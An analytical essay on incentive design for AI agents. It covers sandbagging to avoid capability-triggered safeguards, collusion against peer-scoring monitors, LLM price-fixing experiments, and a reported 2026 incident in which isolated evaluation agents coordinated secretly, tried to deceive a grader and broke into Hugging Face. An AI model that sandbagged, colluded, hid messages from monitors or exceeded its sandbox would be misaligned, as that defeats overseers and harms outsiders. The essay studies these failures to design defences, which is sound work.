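Some combinations of goals are impossible to achieve under any rules. A designer who knows which ones can avoid looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that use neither payments nor randomness. If at least three outcomes are possible and agents may rank them in any order, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one agent always gets its favourite. So a designer who lets agents vote on three or more plans can't count on honest votes. An agent whose favourite can't win will often do better by voting for its second choice.

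The theorem doesn't apply if agents' preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose five agents that share a fishery want monthly limits of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 tons, and each prefers a limit closer to its own. If the group adopts the average, 7.6, the agent that wants 12 can push the limit above 25 by asking for 100. If the group adopts the middle request, 7, that agent can't raise the limit by exaggerating. But it could still raise the limit to 9 by using false names to open two more accounts that ask for 12.

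The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem (1983) is about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. If trade might or might not be worthwhile, no rule can secure every worthwhile trade unless it forces someone to take part or an outsider pays a subsidy. For example, if the item is worth 4 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, the VCG rule keeps both honest by having the buyer pay 4 and the seller receive 6, so an outsider has to supply the missing 2.

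If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 2.5 higher than the seller's. The two then get about 84% of the possible gains. A designer therefore can't promise that capable agents will always find a deal that benefits both, and a failed negotiation isn't proof that either agent is badly built.

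A third limit involves budget balance, meaning that the payments among the agents add up to zero. In general, no rule can make honesty the best choice whatever others do, always choose the most valuable outcome and balance the budget. Suppose five agents value a slot on a shared machine at 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1. The winner pays 8 in Vickrey's auction. If the organiser divides that 8 equally among the five, the agent that values the slot at 8 receives 1.6. It could raise its share to almost 2 by bidding 9.9, so honesty is no longer its best choice.

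The organiser can keep the agents bidding honestly by refunding each one a fifth of what the price would have been without that agent. The price would have been 6 without either one of the two highest bidders, and 8 without any one of the others, so the refunds add up to 7.2. The remaining 0.8 of the payment has to go outside the group. If the organiser keeps it, they have a reason to push up the price with fake bids.

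### Agents that hide their abilities

So far the agents have only supplied information, and the designer has made the decision. AI agents also act, and their designers may not know what they can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to such agents. The paper is a preliminary draft with deliberately simple examples and no experiments.

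In the model, an agent knows what it wants, what it believes and which actions it can take. It makes a report, receives an instruction, learns something about the situation and then acts. Its payoff is what it gets from the outcome plus a reward that the designer sets. The designer can also forbid actions. A report can be a statement, a test score, a request to run a command, or a record of behaviour during a trial period.

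Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents can hide abilities but can't fake them. For example, a model that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a model that can't break in has no way to pass. An agent can therefore imitate a less able agent but not a more able one.

A new revelation principle follows from this. If a designer can achieve an outcome in equilibrium, it can do so with rules under which every agent reports honestly and obeys instructions it is able to carry out. The designer has to check honesty and obedience together, because an agent that would gain nothing by only lying or only disobeying might still gain by pretending to be weak and then misusing the permissions it receives.

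AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and one of the paper's examples shows when an agent benefits from it. An agent chooses a number that should match a target between 0 and 1, such as the right amount to spend on a repair. Only the agent can see the target, not the designer. The agent prefers to overshoot by an amount *b*, its bias, and an agent of ability *c* can't choose a number above *c*. The designer can impose a cap. A low cap limits overshooting but makes the agent fall short when the target is high. The best cap is 1 − *b*, where the largest shortfall equals the overshoot the agent wants.

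Suppose bias grows with ability, so that *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1.

| Ability shown in a test | Bias | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

If the designer sets the cap by the test score, an agent of ability 1 gains by scoring 0.85, because its cap rises from 0.70 to 0.76. It does best by scoring about 0.79. In this example, the average squared error rises by only about 4%, but the designer can no longer tell the most able agents from middling ones.

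Agents have no reason to sandbag if the cap never falls as the score rises. When bias grows with ability, the best schedule of this kind is a single cap for everyone, so the test adds nothing. That cap is about 0.75 if all abilities up to 1 are equally common. Testing works much better when bias shrinks with ability. If *b* is 0.5 − 0.4*c*, an agent of ability 1 gets a cap of 0.90 and one of ability 0.85 gets a cap of 0.84. The weaker agent would like the looser cap but can't score high enough to get it.

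AI companies' safety policies look more like the case where a model benefits from sandbagging. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all require more safeguards as models show more dangerous abilities, so a model that aims to avoid restrictions has a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions. A model could also come to underperform without understanding its situation, if developers keep retraining the versions they catch misbehaving and leave the others unchanged.

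A developer could look for sandbagging by giving a model the same test with and without consequences. A much better score when nothing is at stake would be a warning sign, as would many scores just below a threshold. Adding a little random noise to a model may also reveal hidden abilities. But some models can tell tests from real use, and there is evidence that models can resist training meant to bring out a hidden ability.

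The example also assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with ability. The right schedule of caps depends on this relationship, which is hard to know for a real model.

### Agents that check one another

A designer who can't verify an agent's report may be able to compare it with another agent's. In another example, adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents test software updates. Half of all updates are sound, and both agents' tests come back clean. The other half contain a fault that shows up in exactly one agent's test. Both agents would rather release every update.

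An agent with a clean test believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's test is clean too, while an agent that finds a fault is certain that the other's test is clean. Because these beliefs differ, the designer can score each agent by comparing its report with the other's.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports clean | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7/9 | 1/9 |
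| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a clean test expects 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from inventing a fault. An agent that finds a fault gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is worth 2/9 more in both cases. The designer also blocks every action except the one that is right given the two reports, and adjusts the rewards to cancel out the agents' preference for releasing updates.

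Bergemann and colleagues prove, much more generally, that large enough rewards can induce agents to follow any rule they are able to follow, if agents that differ in aims or abilities also hold different beliefs about one another. There is some evidence that peer scoring helps with real models. According to the paper, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used it to recover most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

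Collusion is a serious weakness. If both agents always report "clean", each scores 7/9 every time, while honest agents average 2/3, and every faulty update goes out. The pact is fragile because either agent could score 1 by reporting a fault instead. But copies of one model, or agents with a private channel, might keep to it. Bergemann and colleagues leave deterring collusion to later work. A designer can watch for it by planting known faults, since two colluding agents' reports will agree suspiciously often.

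Another of their schemes bases each agent's reward on the gap between the two agents' actions. If one agent wants to overshoot by 0.2 and the other to undershoot by 0.2, one version of the scheme cuts both errors to 0.02. The gap shows how biased each agent is, but only because the designer already knows how their biases are related.

A designer could also appoint a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. The weaker system can't do the job itself, but it can see how biased the stronger one is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. But the monitor may have a bias of its own. Suppose the monitor prefers to overshoot by 0.1, while the stronger system prefers to overshoot by 0.3 if it is biased and by 0 otherwise. The powers the designer should give the monitor then depend on how likely the stronger system is to be biased.

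| Chance that the stronger system is biased | Best power to give the monitor |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Approve or reject the system as a whole |
| About 9% to 12% | Limit which actions the system may take |
| Above about 12% | Set the system's rewards |

A monitor that sets rewards will steer the stronger system to the monitor's own preferred result, which is off by 0.1 every time. Giving the monitor this power is worthwhile only if the error would otherwise often be 0.3. A more biased monitor should have less power.

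Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that makes honesty the monitor's best choice, as long as its bias has a known limit. If the monitor misstates the stronger system's bias, the rewards give that system an incentive to take extreme actions that the monitor strongly wants to avoid. But an honest monitor that misjudges the bias by 0.05 would also cause extreme actions in 5% of cases. The menu is therefore a poor choice wherever one extreme action could do lasting harm.

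### Three proposals for AI institutions

*Institutional AI* proposes changing a model's payoffs because of the concern that training can't guarantee its preferences. As with the fine in the pool, the designer imposes a sanction that reduces a rule-breaker's payoff by more than it could gain from breaking the rule, so complying becomes its best choice "regardless of internal preferences".

The paper calls compliance a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, but its proof shows only that no agent gains by breaking the rules when all the others comply. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 1 if the other agent complies and 3 if the other breaks it too. With a sanction of 2, an agent that expects the other to comply will also comply, but if each expects the other to break the rule, both will break it. The proof also assumes that every violation brings a sanction, and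 it doesn't cover agents that break the rules together.

The sanctions would follow a "governance graph", which maps the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. A public document sets out the rules. One program checks the agents' logged actions and messages against those rules, and another imposes the penalties. The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. It would treat a small pricing error the same way as a cartel. A graph with warnings, fines and ways to regain good standing can fit the penalty to the offence, but it has 18 or more settings that the designer could get wrong.

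*Institutional AI* overstates how well this approach scales. It argues that the designer has to verify the graph only once and then track 100 standings, instead of checking all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents for harmful interactions. But an agent's gain from breaking a rule can depend on which other agents are present, as Y's gain depended on having a second account. A monitor that looks for collusion also has to compare agents with one another, which brings back much of the work the graph was meant to save. The researchers have so far tested the approach only on price-fixing and plan to search for loopholes later.

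In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) applies similar reasoning inside a single AI system. Modules for functions such as reasoning, knowledge and rules would compete for computing resources. If one module made up a fact, the knowledge module would detect the conflict with its records, and the offending module would lose resources in later rounds. Each module should then lose the fewest resources by behaving honestly.

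People would still decide which modules exist, set how strongly they restrain one another, and watch for drift. For example, if the rules module's share of resources fell to almost nothing, the system would be losing its capacity for restraint. Chai warns that designers have biases of their own and that the modules might settle into bland answers that avoid offence but don't help anyone. He therefore considers human oversight a permanent requirement and aims for a system that people can correct rather than one that is right from the start.

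The proposal is conceptual, and Chai reports no experiments. It also has an advantage over the other two because the developer of a single system decides what every module gains and loses, while the designer of a market or a treaty does not have that control over agents that belong to other people.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for populations of separate agents and applies them to scientific publishing by AI. The principles cover shared contributions, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent judgement, correction of errors, human direction and revision of the rules. To encourage contributions, he suggests that an agent's operator earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit new ones. Access would then depend on contributing, unlike in the five-agent pool, where agents that withhold contributions still get an equal share.

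He expects agents to game the credits by writing shallow reviews or colluding, so the reviews would need reviewing too. He also wants reviewers to come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, because agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right.

Törnberg leaves open what effect his principles have. He proposes giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different rules and comparing the results, which is easier with software than with people. That is the right test, but nobody has yet tried it on these principles. He runs a journal for AI agents that follows five of them, so he has a stake in the outcome.

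### Whether incentives work whatever agents prefer

*Institutional AI* makes the boldest claim of the three, that an institution can secure compliance without anyone knowing what the agents want. But in the five-agent pool, the fine needed depends heavily on what they want. A reliable fine of 7 deters an agent that cares only about its own units, because withholding gains it 6. If an agent also values each unit the others lose as much as a unit it gains, the 16 units they lose make withholding worth 22 to it, so the fine must exceed that. If it values their losses five times as much, the fine must exceed 86, which is more than a deposit of 60 can cover.

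For any particular preference of this kind, some fine is large enough, but no single fine is large enough for all of them. The peer-scoring theorem has the same limitation, because its rewards must outweigh the differences in what agents might want. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited, which is reasonable during training, when a reward is a number that the developer chooses. After release, the agent's owner may be the one who pays a fine, and the agent may not care about it.

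Taking an action away works whatever the agent prefers. An agent without a password to the payroll system can't pay itself, however much it wants to. In the mathematics, a forbidden action carries an infinite penalty, but in practice someone has to block it, and the protection depends on how hard the block is to get around.

How well incentives work also depends on what the designer can measure. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards achieve nothing if the designer can measure neither an agent's actions nor its situation, and can produce the best possible result if the designer can measure both exactly. Most real monitoring falls between these extremes. *Institutional AI* relies on logs of actions and messages, yet it cites evidence that models can hide messages in ordinary text. If measured violations fall but the harm attributed to them does not, the agents have probably learned to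 evade detection.

The assumption that agents can't influence the enforcer may be the hardest to meet. Törnberg opens with OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, an attempt to learn more about how the evaluation worked.

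A sanction deters an agent only as much as the least the agent could spend to escape it. Suppose an agent in the pool gains 6 units by withholding and faces a fine of 60, but can avoid the fine by spending 5 to alter the log. It still comes out 1 ahead, and raising the fine to 600 would not change that. The designer has to make the log harder to alter, for example by storing it where no agent can write to it and having an outsider compare it with a separate record.

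A designer doesn't need to know exactly what each agent wants, as long as the agents' aims fall within a known range, the sanctions outweigh the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules, and an agent would do worse by cheating the enforcer than by complying. An agent whose aims might lie outside that range shouldn't have access to any action whose harm the group couldn't repair.

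## Keeping cooperation from harming outsiders

Reputations, contracts and sanctions can hold a group together whether its members are protecting a fishery or overcharging customers. Repeated dealings give price-fixers a reason to keep their word, private messages help them settle terms, and the threat of punishment stops them from undercutting one another. Because anything that makes cooperation more durable can also make collusion more durable, a designer has to check whether the group's success harms outsiders.

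### What holds a cartel together

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to supply. At a price of *p*, buyers want 30 − *p* units per round. They buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price falls to 10. Buyers then take 20 units, and neither seller makes a profit.

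The sellers' best joint price is 20. They then sell 10 units at a profit of 10 each, so each seller earns 50 a round. A seller that charges slightly less than 20 takes every customer and earns almost 100, so undercutting gains it about 50. If its rival responds by charging 10 from then on, it earns nothing more. Keeping the price at 20 is at least as good if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

so δ must be at least 0.5. The price war doesn't have to be permanent. If δ is 0.9, two rounds of it cost the undercutter about 86 on average, more than the 50 it gained.

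At a price of 10, buyers get 20 units that are worth 200 more to them in total than they pay. At a price of 20, they get 10 units that are worth only 50 more. The cartel costs them 150 a round. The sellers gain 100 of this. Nobody gets the other 50, because buyers give up 10 units that were worth more to them than they cost to supply.

These figures suggest a test for telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion: whether the group could repay outsiders in full and still come out ahead. The cartel fails because its members gain 100 and would owe 150. The five-agent pool passes if the organiser creates the extra units without anyone losing anything. It fails if a sixth person supplies those 50 units, because repaying that person would use up the members' combined gain of 50. Applying the test requires someone to measure the outsiders' losses. Even a group that passes harms outsiders if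 it leaves their losses unrepaid.

A cartel is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the profit but can still capture all of it by undercutting the others. A cartel is also weaker when sellers are slow to detect cheating, for example because sales vary so much that a seller can't tell a rival's price cut from a quiet week.

| Sellers | Rounds before the others notice a price cut | Smallest δ at which the cartel holds |
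|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 |

Pricing software helps cartels by shortening the rounds. Suppose two sellers have a 30% chance of still competing with each other in a month. If they change prices monthly, δ is 0.3 and the cartel fails. If software changes prices daily, the same monthly chance gives a δ of about 0.96, and the cartel holds easily. Public price lists also help cartels, because sellers notice a price cut at once, but buyers need them to find the best offer.

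The calculation shows that a cartel can last once it exists, but not that sellers will form one without talking, because charging 10 is also an equilibrium. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents reach the higher price.

### AI agents that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself between rounds. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The agents couldn't send each other messages and were not told that their competitor was a machine.

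Prices still settled above the level that competition would produce in a single round. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In one, they repeated that the agent should protect profits. In the other, they noted that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Agents with the profit version charged more, and their combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. A regulator who read either version would probably see nothing wrong with it.

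The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices up to avoid a price war, but the notes alone are weak evidence because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned one. However, when Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Cartels punish undercutting in the same way, although these agents had never agreed to form one.

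Fish and colleagues report that their results with GPT-4, now a very old model, also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different pricing agents. They add that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The experiments don't show that those tools collude, since real firms have more competitors, changing costs and human managers.

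Anthropic's experiment used newer models and larger groups, of three to eight sellers. In the runs with a private channel, one agent warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. Anthropic also counts the matching prices in the runs without a channel as collusion, but competing sellers with the same costs would end up charging the same price too. To tell the difference, an observer has to compare that price with the wholesale cost, and Anthropic gives no price levels for those runs.

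### A written ban compared with enforced rules

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* tested it in a market where two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude without communicating if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers scored this division of the market from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), relative to what competing firms with the same costs would do.

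They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored production and market shares and enforced public rules with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeat offenders, and firms could earn back good standing.

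| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made almost no difference overall. For pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The enforced rules, by contrast, lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Profits also fell by about 16% compared with no rules, but that figure includes the fines.

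The program fined firms 427 times, or nearly five times per run, and took at least one action in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents therefore kept drifting towards collusion and needed repeated correction. Designers should plan for continued enforcement rather than expect a rule alone to deter agents.

The enforcement program and the researchers' score also relied on mostly the same measures: how specialised each firm was and how concentrated each market was. Agents that learned to keep those numbers low while still holding back production would have passed both checks. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may game fixed thresholds. A better check would measure what buyers paid and how much they got, which no firm can disguise by rearranging its product range.

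The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices that came with them. Every round, agents under the enforced rules read an update on their status, the penalties and how to recover, and these repeated reminders may explain part of the effect. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a ban without consequences is not enough, at least for the three 2025 models in the study.

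### When resistance to exploitation turns into collusion

Training can also change how willing agents are to collude. In the simulated contest Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied and formed cartels. Anderson reports that it also refused to pay refunds, and that all of this stopped when Anthropic left out the training in resisting hostile agents and in business tasks.

This is useful evidence because the behaviour changed when Anthropic changed the training. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether learning to resist exploitation was enough on its own to produce cartels.

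The link is plausible, though. An agent that learns to see others as opponents may stop trusting a hostile supplier, as its principal wants, but it may also start treating a customer who asks for a refund as an opponent. Joining a cartel would fit the same outlook, since a cartel protects the agent from its rivals at customers' expense. Developers who train agents to be hard to exploit should therefore measure how customers fare as well as how much money the agent makes. Anderson notes that AI companies publish hardly any multi-agent tests of this kind with their models.

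### Unsanctioned cooperation in the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 also harmed an outsider by cooperating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' records and their 70,000 messages and files to trace how about 1,200 of them came to work together on an unsanctioned message board, and why about 700 joined the attack. The investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

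The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass. They soon had answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They put much of their joint effort into deceiving this imagined grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

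The group quickly built its own institutions. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents passed on. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources, asked one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. After cases of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Honest groups use the same tools to divide work, protect a commons and keep out impostors.

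Some agents gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably end their runs. One agent agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds. The first agent weighed its reluctance against "continuity and fairness" and apparently went ahead.

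Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

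### What held the group together

Self-interest explains part of this. An automated analysis assigned one or more motives to each of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the grader, which might have helped them pass, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Posting a discovery also took an agent very little effort, so much of the sharing was closer to coordination than to the sacrifice that a social dilemma involves.

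The experiments that ended an agent's run are harder to explain. An agent can't benefit from information that arrives after it has stopped, and it has no later rounds when others could reward or punish it. These agents should have refused for the same reason that members of the five-agent pool withhold in a known last round. One did, removing its own experiment shortly before it finished because the risk to its task was too high. But Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

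Some of the volunteers thought they had already failed. An agent that had seen an illicit answer expected the grader to disqualify it, so it thought it would lose almost nothing by sacrificing its remaining time. That doesn't explain why it would make the sacrifice at all. At least one volunteer hesitated because it still had a very large budget left.

Training is a better explanation, and OpenAI partly blames it. An agent used to working as a subordinate may treat a stranger's message as an assignment. About 95% of the agents were also copies of one internal research model, so an argument that persuaded one of them would probably persuade many. These explanations are compatible, and the investigation wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

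The answer matters because an agent that cares about its peers but not about outsiders can be a more reliable cartel member than a selfish one. The usual hope for breaking up a cartel is that its members will cheat on one another, and they gain less from cheating if they care about each other's profits. Suppose each of the two sellers values its rival's profit at a fraction *w* of its own. The cartel then holds if δ is at least (1 − *w*)/2. If *w* is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If *w* is 1, the cartel would hold even in a single round, because the 50 that a seller gains by undercutting is offset by the 50 its rival loses.

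The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and agreed seven questions with them in advance. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the earlier message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using since May. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits.

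They also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. The scale of the attack is therefore much better established than the reasons for it. The high participation rate also covers only agents that had already found the message board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to an invitation.

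### What the counter-measures cost

Separating agents makes it harder for them to plan together, but complete separation is difficult. OpenAI's agents found an unintended channel, and the pricing agents needed only public prices to coordinate. A market operator could publish prices late or in less detail, which would make it harder for a cartel to spot undercutting. But buyers would also find it harder to compare offers, and a seller could still collect current prices by posing as a customer.

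Keeping agents separate also loses the benefits of working together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working alone on assigned sections of the code found 21. The group had an advantage, because it used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere. In the sections that both methods searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a company that forbade its agents to talk would have missed most of what the group found. Separation doesn't always prevent harm either, since the agents that jammed the job queue with millions of requests had no means of coordinating.

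A compromise is to let agents communicate only where their principals can read the messages, and to have someone read them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seldom tried to hide from people, and according to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests. A readable channel preserves most useful cooperation, but it does little against sellers that collude through prices alone, and agents that know they are monitored may move to another channel. It is a warning sign if messages become shorter or stranger while the agents coordinate as well as before.

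There is poor evidence that mixing different models prevents collusion, though people often suggest it because copies of one model tend to reason alike. Without rules, mixed pairs in the market experiment had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Each firm profits from dividing the market whichever model it uses. Mixing should help more when agents make the same mistakes because of a shared habit rather than a shared incentive. But it also makes useful cooperation harder, since separately designed agents may have different standards for a fair split.

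The case for variety is stronger for monitors. Anderson recommends that a monitor come from a different model family than the agents it watches, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. This barely reduces useful cooperation, because the monitor doesn't have to work with the agents.

A reward for reporting a cartel is meant to turn its members against one another. If δ is 0.9, staying in the two-seller cartel is worth 500 to each member. A seller that both undercuts and reports its partner earns about 100 plus the reward, so the reward has to exceed 400 for reporting to be worthwhile. A fine of that size on the partner could fund the reward. But if the seller values its partner's profit as much as its own, the fine cancels out the reward and the seller has no reason to report.

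Before offering any reward, developers should take the simpler step of giving agents like those in the Hugging Face attack a reporting channel and telling them that using it is part of the job. Some of the agents in that attack thought of alerting a human but decided it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. It is unknown whether this step would have been enough, since none of the agents looked for a channel.

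Rewards for reporting conspiracies may lead agents to report honest colleagues. Members of a legitimate team may then share less with each other, in case someone reports an ordinary conversation as a conspiracy. Rewarding only reports that independent evidence confirms reduces this problem, but it also discourages agents that have seen only part of a scheme from reporting it. A large number of reports against one successful competitor probably means that its rivals are using the system to harm it.

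Independent audit interferes least with useful cooperation, because agents can work together and an auditor checks afterwards how everyone else was affected. In a market, the auditor can compare prices with costs. If the wholesale price falls and no seller passes on any of the saving, the sellers are probably not competing. To deter the two-seller cartel, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught in a round must be at least the 50 that each seller gains from colluding. An auditor that catches 10% of offences therefore needs to fine each seller 500. With a fine that large, honest sellers may avoid even harmless cooperation, such as agreeing on a safety standard, for fear that an auditor will mistake it for collusion.

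Audits can also come too late and be expensive. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators' analysis then used about $400,000 in computing credits. Such an audit can lead to better rules, but it can't undo a break-in. Where a group of agents could do lasting damage to outsiders, the designer also needs to limit what the agents can reach, even though this will sometimes block useful work.

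The auditor's independence needs protection too. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI selected and under terms it could decline to offer again. They say they disclosed anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. But an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for its next investigation has a reason to be lenient, and the outsiders it is meant to protect can't check whether it was. Letting those outsiders, such as customers or a company like Hugging Face, appoint the auditor would remove that reason, although the company being audited would have to trust them with its secrets.

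## Testing an arrangement before relying on it

Designers should try to break an arrangement before anyone depends on it, because an audit after someone has exploited it can't undo the damage. They should test it even if theory shows that it can work. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in a social dilemma. But when they tried all four on the same AI models, the models achieved 80% of the possible gains with the best mechanism and 23% with the worst.

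### Seven tests

Each test changes only one thing about the arrangement. The designer should decide beforehand which results would stop deployment, because a bad result is easy to explain away later.

| Test | What to measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the remedy off | Honest members' earnings with and without it | They earn no more with it, after paying its costs |
| Mix different types of agent | Each type's earnings, in several mixes | An honest type would do better by staying out |
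| Select for the highest earners | Each type's share of the population over time | Exploiters spread from a small share |
| Add a deliberate exploiter | Its gain and the honest members' losses | Attacking pays better than cooperating |
| Add errors and lost messages | Rounds needed to recover | Recovery takes longer than the usual gap between errors |
| Admit newcomers | Earnings of newcomers and existing members | Honest newcomers gain nothing by joining, or exploiters gain by rejoining under new names |
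| Remove the enforcer | How fast cooperation falls, and whether it returns | Permanent damage occurs before anyone could replace the enforcer |

The designer should also record what outsiders lose in each test, since a group that passes all seven could be a very durable cartel.

An average score can hide an exploiter. Suppose a score of 0 means every member of the five-agent pool ends a round with 10 units, and a score of 1 means every member ends with 20. If all five contribute in 80% of rounds and none do in the rest, the score is 0.8. If one agent never contributes and the others always do, that agent gets 26 units a round, the others get 16 each, and the score is still 0.8. The designer therefore needs each member's earnings as well as the average.

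The number of runs also matters. If an arrangement survives three runs out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty successes out of 30 lower that limit to about 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Faulty test software can produce convincing results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark, which had recorded the software's default answers as models' choices and compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. One striking result came entirely from a zero that the analysis had silently inserted. Tests of reasoning models are especially prone to such errors because these models can reach their token limit before they answer. If a fifth of answers are unreadable and the software counts them as contributions, a group that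 contributes 60% of the time will appear to contribute 68% of the time. Testers should keep the raw answers and count unreadable ones as missing.

### The same models under different remedies

Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, covers the first three tests. It uses four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma gives two cooperators 2 points each and two defectors 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0.
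- The public goods game is a three-player version of the pool with a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the trust game, the investor can put in another $4, and the partner's business quadruples the money.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Charging $4 against a rival's $5 therefore brings $6 instead of $5, and the same logic leads both down to $2.

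The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the games. Under repetition and reputation, the probability of another round (δ) was 0.8, and models saw up to three past rounds. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed each round. The models made over 50,000 decisions in total.

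In these results, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Remedy | Average over four games | Public goods game alone | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, based on a partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.17 | Not tested |
| Reputation, adding the records of past partners | 0.23 | 0.10 | Not tested |
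| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated regularly. Repetition looks fairly effective on average, but it recovered only a third of the possible gains in the public goods game, where punishing defectors also harms agents that cooperated. A designer whose problem resembles the public goods game should give the third column more weight than the second.

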